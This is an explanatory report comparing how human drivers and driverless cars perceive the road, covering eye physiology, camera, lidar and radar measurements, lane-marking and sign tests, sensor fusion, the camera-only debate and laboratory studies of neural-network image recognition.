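# How people and driverless cars perceive the road: sensors, altered traffic signs, robustness tests and the intent people see in the car

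## How a person and a car each take in a road scene

Driverless cars, and cars that help a person drive, depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn signals from the road into a list of objects, signs, lanes and free space. Human drivers do the same job with their eyes and years of practice. Engineers designed roads for human eyes, so the car has to work with signs and markings meant for people. It can measure things that drivers can't see, but it can also miss things that any driver would notice.

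In *Sensor Fusion*, a University of Michigan white paper, Schoettle (2017) rated machines better on reaction time and consistency, and human drivers better on reasoning, perception and sensing. The machines have changed a good deal since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has passed 200 million miles with no human driving, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

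An ordinary scene is enough to compare how a person and a car perceive the road. A car is approaching a junction at dusk. A branch covers half of the stop sign, and a pedestrian stands on the kerb beside it.

### The driver

The driver sees only a tiny part of the scene sharply. The fovea, the spot on the retina with the densest light receptors, takes up 1% of the retina or less, yet it accounts for half of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. These figures come from *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022), a review of 60 studies of driving, walking and flying. Beyond the central 4 to 5 degrees, vision is coarser and slightly weaker in colour. It is also subject to crowding, which makes objects that sit close together hard to identify for reasons beyond blur. Crowding would probably affect a sign among leaves with a person next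 to it.

Drivers move their eyes several times a second, in jumps called saccades. The brain suppresses visual input during each jump, and looking at a sign takes drivers' eyes off the road. Their gaze mostly rests on the stretch of road that the car will reach in about two seconds, with quick glances at mirrors, instruments and scenery, according to *Gaze Strategies in Driving*. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, a case study of one driver on real roads, reported that the driver glanced sideways at most road signs, including a stop sign, sometimes from far away.

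Drivers use peripheral vision to detect objects and central vision to identify them. In a simulator experiment that Vater and colleagues describe, participants could notice with their peripheral vision that a sign had changed, for example from a stop sign to a yield sign, but they had to look straight at it to know which sign it now was. So the driver at the junction probably sees at first only that there is something upright at the roadside.

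Whether a driver glances at a sign depends partly on expectation. In *What controls attention in natural environments?*, Shinoda and colleagues (2001) showed drivers stop signs for limited periods in a virtual environment. How well drivers detected the signs depended heavily on their instructions and on what surrounded the sign. The researchers inferred that drivers have to search actively for signs, and that what they have learnt about where things tend to be governs how often they search. This knowledge should help drivers recognise a half-hidden sign, because someone who expects a stop sign at a junction needs to see only part of the red octagon, but it should also make them more likely to miss a sign in an unusual place.

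Drivers also look more at road users who are relevant to what they are doing. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at complex urban intersections. The drivers looked within 2 degrees of 72.8% of the road users who mattered to the turn and 27.8% of those who did not. A minute later they could pick out pictures of only 36.1% of the relevant ones, though the researchers attributed the low rates to weaknesses in the memory test. Drivers also recognised 18% of the road users whom their gaze had never come within 10 degrees of, so an eye tracker gives an incomplete record of what a driver took in.

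In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, viewers of road videos clicked where they thought a hazard would appear, and their guesses converged most between 2 and 0.5 seconds before it appeared. Vater and colleagues report in their review that drivers can also detect a hazard 200 to 400 milliseconds before looking directly at it. The effect of experience is less settled. The same review reports that expert drivers look mainly at the road ahead while novices look around more widely, but *Gaze Strategies in Driving* reports that experienced drivers scan more widely in traffic. The type of road may explain the difference, since nearly everything that matters on a motorway is in front of the driver.

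### The car

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides a car's perception into four stages. Sensors capture signals, then software cleans, aligns and combines them. Algorithms then find, classify and track the objects, and the system passes on a list of each object's position, velocity and class label.

The camera supplies an image, a grid of coloured pixels, and only the camera can read a sign's lettering or the colour of a traffic light. Dusk weakens it much as it weakens the eye. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and its output is a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions that traces the surfaces around the car. It brings its own light, so darkness hardly matters, though heavy rain, fog or snow can degrade it. Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves and copes best with bad weather,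 but it gives a coarser picture. (Range and angular resolution, the smallest angle between two points that an eye or sensor can tell apart, vary widely among the three.)

At the junction, the camera image shows a red patch broken up by leaves. The lidar registers a flat plate on a post with twigs in front of it, and a person-sized shape next to it. The radar measures the pedestrian's distance and a speed near zero. Not every car has all three sensors. Gupta and Passerone's list of recent vehicles includes Teslas with 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, and Waymo's current system, which has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

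The car's cameras point in every direction, so it doesn't have to choose where to look. The hard part is identifying what the pixels and points represent, which it does with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers train the network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting its numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. A detection network typically draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. A low threshold lets in more objects that aren't there, while a high one discards half-hidden signs. Finding road signs in camera images and reading them is called traffic sign recognition.

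Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next. This gives each object's speed and direction, and it can keep a sign on the list when the moving branch hides it for a few frames. In a motorway example from Waymo (2021), a car goes out of view behind a slow lorry, and the software keeps a record that the car may still be there before attempting to merge.

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Engineers can do this early, using the raw data; midway, using features that networks have extracted from each sensor; or late, using each sensor's finished decision. Gupta and Passerone note that early and midway fusion mix the data before each sensor has been checked separately, so a fault in one can spread into the shared estimate. They add that late fusion makes cross-checking easier but may lose some of the information available from the sensors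 jointly. Comparing sensors helps in another case from Waymo, where the camera finds a stop sign and the lidar shows that it is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

Some cars also carry a stored map. Before starting service in an area, Waymo maps its lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. The car then matches this map with live sensor data to work out its position. If the map contains the stop sign, the branch matters much less, though the map doesn't help the car detect the pedestrian. The map is the closest thing the car has to a driver's expectations, and it has a similar weakness, because it won't include a temporary sign put up that morning. Waymo therefore treats the map as one more input, like a sensor, and relies on live perception to detect detours and temporary stop signs.

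The planner turns all this into motion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for fast reactions. A second network, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text together and answers in text or driving decisions), handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in an otherwise clear lane. It is too slow for real-time control, so it contributes only hints. A third component uses both networks to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. Waymo says a separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. At the junction, the result should be a smooth stop at the line, with allowance for a pedestrian who may step out. This is a company's account of the intended design of its own product, with little information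 on how often the parts work.

### Three errors and what they do to the car

A missed detection leaves a real object off the list of detected objects. If the car misses the stop sign and the sign isn't on its map either, the planner won't brake for it and the car may enter the junction at speed. Missing a pedestrian is worse because the planner treats the space where the person stands as free.

A false detection adds something that isn't there to the car's list of detected objects. The car then typically brakes unnecessarily, which is dangerous mainly to whoever is following. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes attacks that use electronic displays to show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, and these can make a car brake hard or speed.

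Misclassification means that the system detects an object but labels it wrongly. In one experiment in the same survey, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. Some wrong labels matter more than others. A car will still leave room for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, but it may not for one labelled as a post, because the prediction software treats posts as stationary.

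The duration of an error also matters, because tracking can compensate for an error that lasts one frame but not one that lasts for the car's whole approach to the sign. A laboratory score calculated frame by frame is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would run the sign.

### Who is there to catch the error

The consequences of a missed sign depend on who is supposed to be watching the road. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. These two levels are driver assistance, and a human driver must supervise at all times because, according to the standard, the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums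 up both levels as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car is driverless within set conditions, such as one service area in a city, and must bring itself to a safe state if something fails. At Level 5 the car is driverless without those conditions.

The levels describe what the driver and the car are each meant to do, but they don't measure quality. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under the standard. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only briefly.

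Under driver assistance, a missed stop sign should lead to a crash only if the driver misses it too, but a driver who has looked away has to take in the scene from scratch. MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards* describes an experiment in which 49 people watched very short dashcam clips between blank screens. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds of video to detect a hazard and 388 to choose which way to steer; those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605. These times don't include raising the head or turning the wheel. The article cites other studies in which attentive drivers took about 1.5 seconds from detecting a hazard to physically avoiding it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres in that time. Vater and colleagues report that drivers doing mental arithmetic react more slowly to changes in the road ahead, even though they look at it more.

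A driverless car has no driver to notice a perception error, so another sensor, the map or the trajectory check has to catch it. The trajectory check is of little use if a pedestrian is missing from every sensor's output. One remaining precaution is to drive more slowly where the sensors cannot see, as Waymo says its cars do on blind curves.

The difference also affects what we can learn from cars on the road. When a supervising driver brakes for a sign the car missed, the driver prevents the crash, so the car's mistake doesn't show up in crash statistics. Waymo similarly argues that supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones, because people may unconsciously help the car through unfamiliar situations. Waymo sells driverless rides, so it has an interest in the argument, but it seems right about the data.

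### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err, though people usually still read it correctly. The attacker typically uses a computer to search for the changes that most disrupt the model's output. Gupta and Passerone describe stop signs with a printed pattern that a common detection network consistently mistook for other objects, and reflective patches that have no effect by day but disrupt sign recognition when headlights strike them at night. Such results are good evidence that a network relies on image features that people ignore or cannot see. They are weaker evidence about how a whole car would behave, because it also uses tracking, other sensors and perhaps a map to decide whether to brake.

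### What each kind of evidence can answer

Sensor measurements show whether a sign or pedestrian is detected, at what distance and in what light. Laboratory experiments that give people and neural networks the same images test whether both rely on the same features to name an object. Attacks with altered signs test the worst errors someone can deliberately cause, while robustness tests measure how fast performance falls with fog, glare or blur. Only the record of vehicles on public roads shows how often errors end in a crash, and it seldom isolates perception as the cause. Studies of pedestrians, passengers and other observers examine what people believe a driverless car can see and whether they treat it as an agent with its own intentions.

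## Measurements: eyes, cameras, lidar and radar compared

Eyes and cameras use the light that reaches them from the scene, while lidar and radar send out their own energy and measure what comes back. Each has weaknesses on ordinary roads, and road agencies have measured several of these weaknesses with equipment already on the market.

### How each sensor takes its reading

A camera's image chip is a grid of light-sensitive elements, each of which produces an electrical signal in proportion to the light that falls on it. The detail the camera can pick out depends on how many pixels cover each degree of its view. A chip 1,920 pixels wide behind a lens that covers 60 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, so each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. With the same chip, a wider lens takes in more of the road but has fewer pixels per degree.

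Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light a sensor can record at the same moment, matters as much as detail. If a car drives towards a low sun and its camera's dynamic range is too small, the sky turns solid white or the shaded pavement turns solid black in the image, and software can't recover a pedestrian from pixels that are all the same.

A camera image contains no distances, so software has to infer them. *Automated Driving Sensor Testing Vehicle* (Hohl, Milojevic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Swiss Federal Roads Office, describes two methods from Mobileye, a large supplier of driving cameras. One compares a vehicle's width in the image with an assumed real width, which causes errors because vehicles vary in width. The other finds where the vehicle touches the road and measures how far that point is below the horizon, which causes errors on slopes. For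 a camera 1.3 m above the road, the contact point is 1.49° below the horizon at 50 m and 1.24° below it at 60 m, so an error of a quarter of a degree in the slope of the road shifts the estimate by about 10 m at these distances.

Lidar avoids this problem by timing a laser pulse. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the pulse's round-trip time. A pulse that hits a pedestrian 100 m away returns after about 0.67 millionths of a second. The Velodyne lidar in the Swiss tests has a stated accuracy of 3 cm, which requires timing to about 0.2 billionths of a second. It takes a reading every 0.1° to 0.4° horizontally, depending on how fast it spins, but its 16 laser channels are 2° apart vertically. At 100 m, the rows of points are 3.5 m apart, so an adult could stand between them. Lidars with more channels have smaller gaps.

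Radar can time its radio waves in the same way, and it also measures speed directly. A wave that bounces off an approaching object returns at a higher frequency because of the Doppler effect. For an object approaching at speed v, the received frequency is f_r = f_t × (1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c), where f_t is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. At road speeds the change is very nearly 2v × f_t/c. For the 76.5 GHz radar in the Swiss tests, a car closing at 10 m/s changes the frequency by about 5,100 Hz. The effect depends only on movement towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian's movement straight across the car's path produces almost no frequency change.

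The radar signal weakens quickly with distance. The wave spreads out on its way to the object and the reflection spreads out again on its way back, and each trip costs a factor of the distance squared. Hohl and colleagues give the received power as

P_r = P_t × G × σ × A / ((4π)² × d⁴),

where P_t is the transmitted power, G the gain of the antenna, A its effective area, d the distance and σ the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects. Doubling the range takes 16 times the power. An object that reflects a hundredth as strongly as another drops out of range at about a third of the distance, which is a disadvantage for pedestrians compared with lorries.

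### The 2017 figures and the newer ones

Schoettle's comparison is still a useful baseline because it puts the eye and the sensors on one scale. The last column of the table gives ranges for Waymo's fifth-generation cars, taken from the company's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*.

| | Smallest angle, 2017 | Width of that angle at 100 m | Working range, 2017 | Waymo's published range |
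|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye | about 0.02° | 3.5 cm | at least 1,000 m by day; about 75 m at night on low beams | – |
| Camera | varies by model | – | about 150 m; 100 m or less for stereo pairs | over 500 m |
| Lidar | about 0.1° | 17 cm | about 200 m | up to 300 m |
| Radar | about 0.5° to 5° | 0.9 to 9 m | about 250 m | – |

Waymo (2024) gives a single combined range for its sixth-generation sensors, which have overlapping views up to 500 m away, day and night. Waymo (2026) adds that the new cameras have 17-megapixel chips and that the car needs fewer than half as many cameras as its predecessor's 29.

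Assuming a 4:3 format and a 60-degree lens, a chip of that size would be about 4,800 pixels wide and have roughly 80 pixels per degree. Telling two points apart takes about two pixels, so the smallest angle the camera could resolve would be 0.025°, close to Schoettle's figure for the eye. This suggests that the best car cameras now more or less match the fovea's resolution.

CleanTechnica's *New Waymo Driver* (2024) contrasts Waymo's mix of sensors with Tesla's reliance on cameras alone. How far a camera-only car can detect a person at night depends on headlights, street lighting and the sensitivity of the camera's chip.

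Sensor makers' stated ranges need some caution. They are the distances at which a sensor can detect something in conditions the maker chose, and they don't measure how often the software recognises a pedestrian at those distances.

### What the figures mean for a pedestrian at night

Lidar with a reading every 0.1° puts about three columns of points on a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 m ahead. These points show that something upright is there and exactly how far away it is, but little about what it is. With enough light, the eye can divide the same width into about 14 parts. A radar with a resolution of 0.5° can't separate the pedestrian from a parked car less than 0.9 m to the side by angle alone, although a difference in distance or speed may still separate them.

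At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² travels 55 m before it stops. Schoettle used 1.6 seconds as a reasonably fast human reaction to an unexpected hazard, which adds 44 m and brings the total to about 100 m. He used 0.5 seconds for an automated car, which adds 14 m and brings the total to about 69 m. On low beams, the driver first sees the pedestrian at about 75 m, and would hit them at about 67 km/h. The automated car would stop with 6 m to spare even if it could see no further than the driver, and lidar or radar should give it much more warning.

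The 0.5-second reaction time is the least well-supported number in this calculation. Schoettle found little published data on the reaction times of automated cars and relied on conversations with people who knew the technology. He also assumed that the car had recognised the hazard and chosen the correct response, and treated the chance of that as a separate matter.

By day the comparison was much closer. Schoettle considered two cars approaching the same crossing at 65 km/h. A driver with a clear view could see the other car 7 seconds or more before the collision, while the lidar detected it just under 6 seconds before. Seeing the car earlier made up for the driver's slower reaction, and both had about 4 seconds to spare. If lidar now reaches 300 m, it would detect the other car nearly 12 seconds before the collision, provided no building or hedge stood in the way.

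### Lane markings

Most lane-keeping systems use a camera to follow painted lines. The paint contains tiny glass beads that reflect headlight beams back towards the car, an effect road engineers measure as retroreflectivity. Engineers chose these materials for human eyes, and road agencies have started to test how well the materials work for cameras.

The most detailed of these tests comes from Minnesota's transport department. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) first filmed marking samples on a closed course in Texas and ran lane-detection software on the images. They rated the software by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of real markings it found. A perfect score is 1. With 10-foot stripes and 30-foot gaps, the software scored 0.72 by day and 0.87 at night. With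 40-foot gaps, its score fell to 0.66 by day and 0.73 at night.

The software detected the painted lines better in the dark, whereas pedestrians are harder to detect then. Headlights make the reflective beads in the paint stand out against black asphalt, and ordinary clothes have nothing similar. The most reflective sample returned about 13 times as much light as the least reflective one but scored only about 5% higher at night. The two samples appeared in the same images, though, so the software may have used one line to help find the other.

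A lane marking's contrast with the road surface seems to matter more than its brightness alone. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, from the Australian and New Zealand road agencies, calls contrast critical for lane detection. Earlier research that Pike and colleagues review puts the contrast ratio needed for reliable detection at 2.5:1 or 3:1.

Sun and rain reduce that contrast. In one of the reviewed studies, Lundkvist and Fors found that lane departure warnings worked 99% of the time on dry main roads, day and night, but 92% on rainy nights and 50% when the sun shone straight at the camera. On a Texas highway, Pike and colleagues found that sun glare lowered the score for every marking pattern they tried. A white stripe followed by a black one scored best, with or without glare.

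They then drove a Ford, a Tesla and two Toyotas, all from 2022, through test sites around Minneapolis, and logged data from a Mobileye camera at 37 sites. The broken-line patterns did not visibly change how the cars drove. On two stretches of Interstate 35W, worn paint made it difficult for one of the Toyotas to find the lines, and the driver had to steer. The Ford and the Tesla drove normally there.

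Most of the unwanted behaviour happened at turning lanes and slip roads. Where the painted edge stopped and no dotted line continued it, cars often drifted towards the opening or drove into it. At some large junctions they tried to follow dotted lines meant for traffic turning from another road, and the driver had to take over. In these cases the camera detected real paint, but the system failed to match the lines to the right traffic, as a driver can. A sharper camera wouldn't fix that.

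Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, compared cars' lane detection before and after road crews repainted the lines. They filmed the dashboard icon that shows whether the car has detected the markings. Some cars stopped detecting the line where its type or colour changed, or where an object lay on it. One took three seconds to detect it again, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 83 m. Another detected a pavement joint as a lane marking.

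Road agencies could change lane markings to suit cameras, but this costs money and the benefits are uncertain. Pike and colleagues recommended lines 6 inches wide instead of 4, but said their evidence was inconclusive. The wider lines had scored lower by day on the closed course. US federal regulators proposed a broad requirement for 6-inch lines in 2020 and dropped it in 2023, after agencies objected to the cost. Some agencies had warned that they might stop painting certain roads, which would be worse for both drivers and cameras.

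### Traffic signs

Road signs also reflect light back toward its source. This helps drivers and cameras see them by headlight at night, but it can overload a lidar's detector, which sits beside the laser and so receives the full reflection. False points can then appear around the sign. Waymo says it has redesigned its lidar to avoid such distortion near highly reflective signs, which confirms that the problem is real but doesn't show how much of it remains.

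Electronic signs cause a different kind of failure in cars, though drivers have no comparable difficulty with them. iMOVE Australia (2020) summarises a trial by the toll-road company Transurban, which observed seven commercial cars over 5,500 km of motorway in south-east Queensland. The cars misread or could not read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in tunnels.

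Flicker is a likely cause on open roads. Many LED signs switch their lamps on and off so fast that the eye blends the flashes together, but a camera with a very short exposure can capture the sign with some or all of its lamps off. If the lamps are lit for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 1-millisecond exposure will often fall entirely within the dark part.

Flicker is a weaker explanation for the problem in tunnels, because a camera normally uses longer exposures in dim light. Some of the cars also took speed limits from a stored map, and satellite positioning usually fails underground, so the camera may not have caused all of it. The trial results date from April 2019, and the rates may be lower in newer cars.

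### Kerbs, glass, water and dark surfaces

A kerb 12 cm high spans only 0.07° at 100 m. That angle is too small for lidar to resolve, though not for the eye, so lidar detects kerbs well only at shorter range. At 20 m the kerb spans about 0.34°, and lidar can easily measure the sudden step in height. A camera has to rely on shading and colour. In Connecticut, Shaon and colleagues recorded a car whose system mistook a raised kerb for a painted line. This mistake may be harmless while the kerb runs along the lane, but not where the kerb curves off into a side road.

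Glass can mislead any sensor that uses light. A laser pulse may pass through a window, so that the sensor measures the distance to the wall behind it, or bounce off at an angle, so that the sensor detects an object where there is none. Schoettle notes that drivers can sometimes use glass to their advantage by looking through the windows of the car beside them.

Like a mirror, standing water reflects the laser beam forwards, away from the car, and leaves a hole in the point cloud. Hohl and colleagues found more points missing on a wet track than in fog, and suggested that wet surfaces affect lidar more than droplets in the air do. Water covering road markings has the same effect. SWARCO's *How Road Markings Can Influence Machine Recognition* reports that lidar has significant weaknesses on wet roads, and that markings with a raised structure perform better because water drains off them. SWARCO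 makes road markings and has a commercial interest in this claim, but the physics is plausible.

Dark surfaces gave the most worrying lidar result in the Swiss study. The researchers drove towards white, grey and black wooden panels, starting 70 m away and ending at 5 m. The number of points on the white and grey panels rose as the car came closer, as expected from the geometry, but on the black panel it dropped sharply at short range. The likely reason was the angle of the beam. In laboratory measurements, black and dark blue surfaces sent back too little light unless the beam hit them squarely, and shiny black was worse than matt.

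This suggests that lidar, like a driver, could have trouble detecting a person in dark clothes. But a body is rounded, and some part of it usually faces the sensor, so testing with a flat panel probably exaggerates the danger. The test also used only one model of lidar, with 16 channels. Waymo says its lidar can detect a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night, but it doesn't say what the pedestrian is wearing.

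### Rain, fog, snow, glare and dirt

For the weather tests, Hohl and colleagues fitted a Lexus with the Velodyne lidar, a Delphi radar and a Mobileye camera. They drove it round a small track near Zurich in sun, rain, fog and snow. Some runs included a walking pedestrian, and others included clothed mannequins and a parked van. For the dirt test, they covered the lidar and the radar with soil and leaves. Their main measure was the false negative rate, the share of objects that a sensor missed.

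The camera's performance fell the most. It tracked the walking pedestrian almost 100% of the time in good light and not at all in the worst light. It missed more vehicles and pedestrians in rain and snow, and it missed children more often than adults. Even in better conditions, it missed more pedestrians at long range, where they cover few pixels, and within 10 m, where the researchers attributed the misses to motion blur. Its distance estimates were poor in all weather and usually too short. At long range, however, it placed the child mannequin too far away, probably because it misclassified it as an adult farther away.

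The radar measured distance precisely in any weather and missed the van less than 10% of the time at every distance. But it kept losing the pedestrian near certain façades, fences and metal containers, and it also reported objects that didn't exist. Overall, it tracked the pedestrian less steadily than the camera did. Tests with mannequins couldn't establish how well the radar detects people, because mannequins reflect radio waves differently from a human body.

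The lidar performed best, but its task was easier. The researchers used it mainly to locate the car by matching the point cloud to a stored map, and this never failed, even when wet snow blocked a quarter of the lidar's view. Losing some points hardly affects the match because walls and buildings are large. Detecting a pedestrian in a snowstorm is harder. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows lidar data in which snowflakes produce dense clouds of false points. In the same recordings, fog, rain and snow blur the camera images, while the radar's main limit is its coarse resolution at long distances.

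The Swiss team concluded that neither the camera nor the radar was good enough on its own to detect pedestrians, and that their car could not have driven safely at night in falling snow. This seems sound for that car, but its camera used an old Mobileye chip, the speeds were low and the fog was fairly thin. The results are therefore a better guide to how each type of sensor tends to fail than to how often a current car would fail.

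Glare and dirt affect people too, but a driver can squint, lower the visor or switch on the wipers. Waymo says that its cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while high beams shine straight at them, and that built-in cleaning systems remove raindrops, grime and ice. In the Swiss test, dirt hardly affected the lidar, but the radar missed the van more often between 40 and 50 m, and the researchers could not explain why.

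### What fusion gains, and what happens when sensors disagree

The case for sensor fusion is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian will miss only 1%, but it will also brake for both sensors' false alarms. A car that brakes only when both detect a pedestrian will have few false alarms but miss 19%. Engineers still have to balance missed pedestrians against false alarms when they add more sensors.

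In practice, different sensors also tend to miss things together to some degree. Schoettle lists heavy rain, snow and fog as limits on eyes, cameras and lidar, and dirt as a problem for every sensor on the car. A large vehicle in front blocks them all. Microphones can help when the view is blocked, because sound can travel around a corner. Waymo's cars use them to locate a siren, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Sensors can also be deceived deliberately, for instance with a laser aimed at the lidar.

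Disagreements about distance are fairly easy to resolve. A standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error. If the camera puts a car at 40 ± 8 m and the radar puts it at 50 ± 0.5 m, the combined estimate is 49.96 m, almost the same as the radar reading. The method assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides of the true distance. The Swiss camera's estimates were usually too short, so engineers would have to correct them first.

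Disagreements about whether an object exists are harder to resolve. If the radar detects something stationary ahead and the camera shows only clear road, the echo may come from a metal fence or from a broken-down lorry in the dark. Averaging the two readings doesn't help, because the lorry is either there or it isn't. The software has to estimate which sensor is more reliable in the current light and weather, and it can wait a moment for more data if the car is far enough from the possible obstacle.

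### The dispute over camera-only driving

Supporters of camera-only driving see such conflicts as a reason to do without the other sensors. They argue that people drive by sight, without lasers, that roads are built for sight, and that a car needs cameras anyway to read signs and traffic lights. Michigan Tech's *Benchmarking Sensors for Vehicle Computer Vision Systems* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been adamant that automated driving doesn't require lidar. It also rates cameras low in cost and lidar high. Supporters also hold that the hard part of driving is understanding the scene, so money for extra sensors would be better spent on improving software. The drift into turning lanes in Minnesota gives this some support, because the cameras there detected the paint but the systems misinterpreted it.

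Waymo argues that safe driving software needs equally resilient inputs, and that lidar and radar help the car keep perceiving the road when a camera's view is limited. It has also cited tests by the American Automobile Association in which cars with cameras and radar often failed to protect pedestrians in the dark. The tests covered driver-assistance systems from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's best camera-only cars. Waymo also has a commercial interest in lidar, as Tesla does in cameras.

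The cost argument is weaker than it was, as Waymo reports that lidar prices have fallen greatly over the past five years and lidar has begun to appear in ordinary consumer cars. The comparison with human drivers isn't entirely reassuring either, since people are poor at detecting pedestrians at night. A camera-only car could improve on them by reacting faster, but only by a small margin. At 100 km/h on a dry road it needs 69 m to stop, while a driver using low beams can detect a pedestrian about 75 m away. On a wet road, with Schoettle's slower reaction time of 0.75 seconds and half the grip, the car needs about 131 m. To stop in time, it would need a more sensitive camera or stronger headlights to detect the pedestrian from farther away, or it would have to slow down. The strongest argument for carrying lidar and radar is that they don't depend on headlights.

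## Laboratory experiments on how people and neural networks recognise images

A car with excellent sensors can still misidentify what they detect. Researchers test whether people and neural networks recognise things in the same way by showing them the same images and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments use photographs of everyday objects, and some use road scenes.

### Distorted photographs and mismatched textures

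Much of the early work came from the University of Tübingen. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) reported twelve experiments, most with five or six participants, and 82,880 trials in total. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. The participant then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as car, bicycle or dog. Three leading networks of the time, trained on ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs, classified the same pictures.

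People and networks did about equally well when the researchers removed or swapped the colours. People did better with all the other distortions, and much better when the researchers blurred or rotated the pictures or added random noise. Unlike people, the networks also gave certain answers more and more often as the pictures got worse, and under heavy noise one network labelled almost everything a bottle.

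The researchers then trained networks directly on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the skill didn't carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, did no better than chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to a person. As an example of why this matters, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a car should recognise objects through a shower of confetti even if its training data contained none.

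A second set of experiments tested whether networks recognised objects by shape or texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten of the study's 97 participants saw these pictures for 300 milliseconds each, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

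The reliance on texture came largely from the training data. When researchers retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Training on both the original and the repainted photographs also made it better at detecting objects in ordinary photographs.

The headline percentages leave out every trial in which the answer matched neither object, and there were many, because the blended pictures were often hard to recognise. Setting two cues against each other also shows only which one a network favours, not how much it depends on each in a normal picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately. They found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs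 and training methods reduce this reliance a good deal.

The two results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a network that depends more on small details than on the overall outline could fail both tests in the way the researchers describe. On a stop sign, the octagon is the outline, while the lettering and any dirt or stickers are details. An older network may not have been able to rely on the octagon when the details were wrong, as a driver can.

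### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose a person and a network each look at 1,000 photographs of road signs and read 950 correctly. Their accuracy is the same, but they may have misread the same 50 signs or 50 different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to tell these cases apart:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

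Here c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 1 means the mistakes fall on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they overlap no more than expected by chance.

In the example, c_exp is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The result then depends on how many signs both of them misread:

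| Signs that both misread | Agreement (c_obs) | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 100% | 1 |

The raw agreement is at least 90% whatever happens, simply because both are usually right. That is why the formula subtracts chance.

On the pictures with mismatched textures, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Networks with quite different designs shared many mistakes with each other but few with people. A low score is good evidence that two systems work differently, but a high score is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can fail on the same hard images.

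Error consistency scores are also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated their margins of error and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the scores are too unstable to rank networks.

Low error consistency between driver and system helps driver assistance because the driver can correct some of the system's mistakes. An attentive driver could correct every sign the system misread in the first row of the table, but none in the last row. However, low consistency also means the driver can't predict the system's mistakes from which signs look difficult. High consistency between networks makes it less useful for a car to check one network with another on the same camera image.

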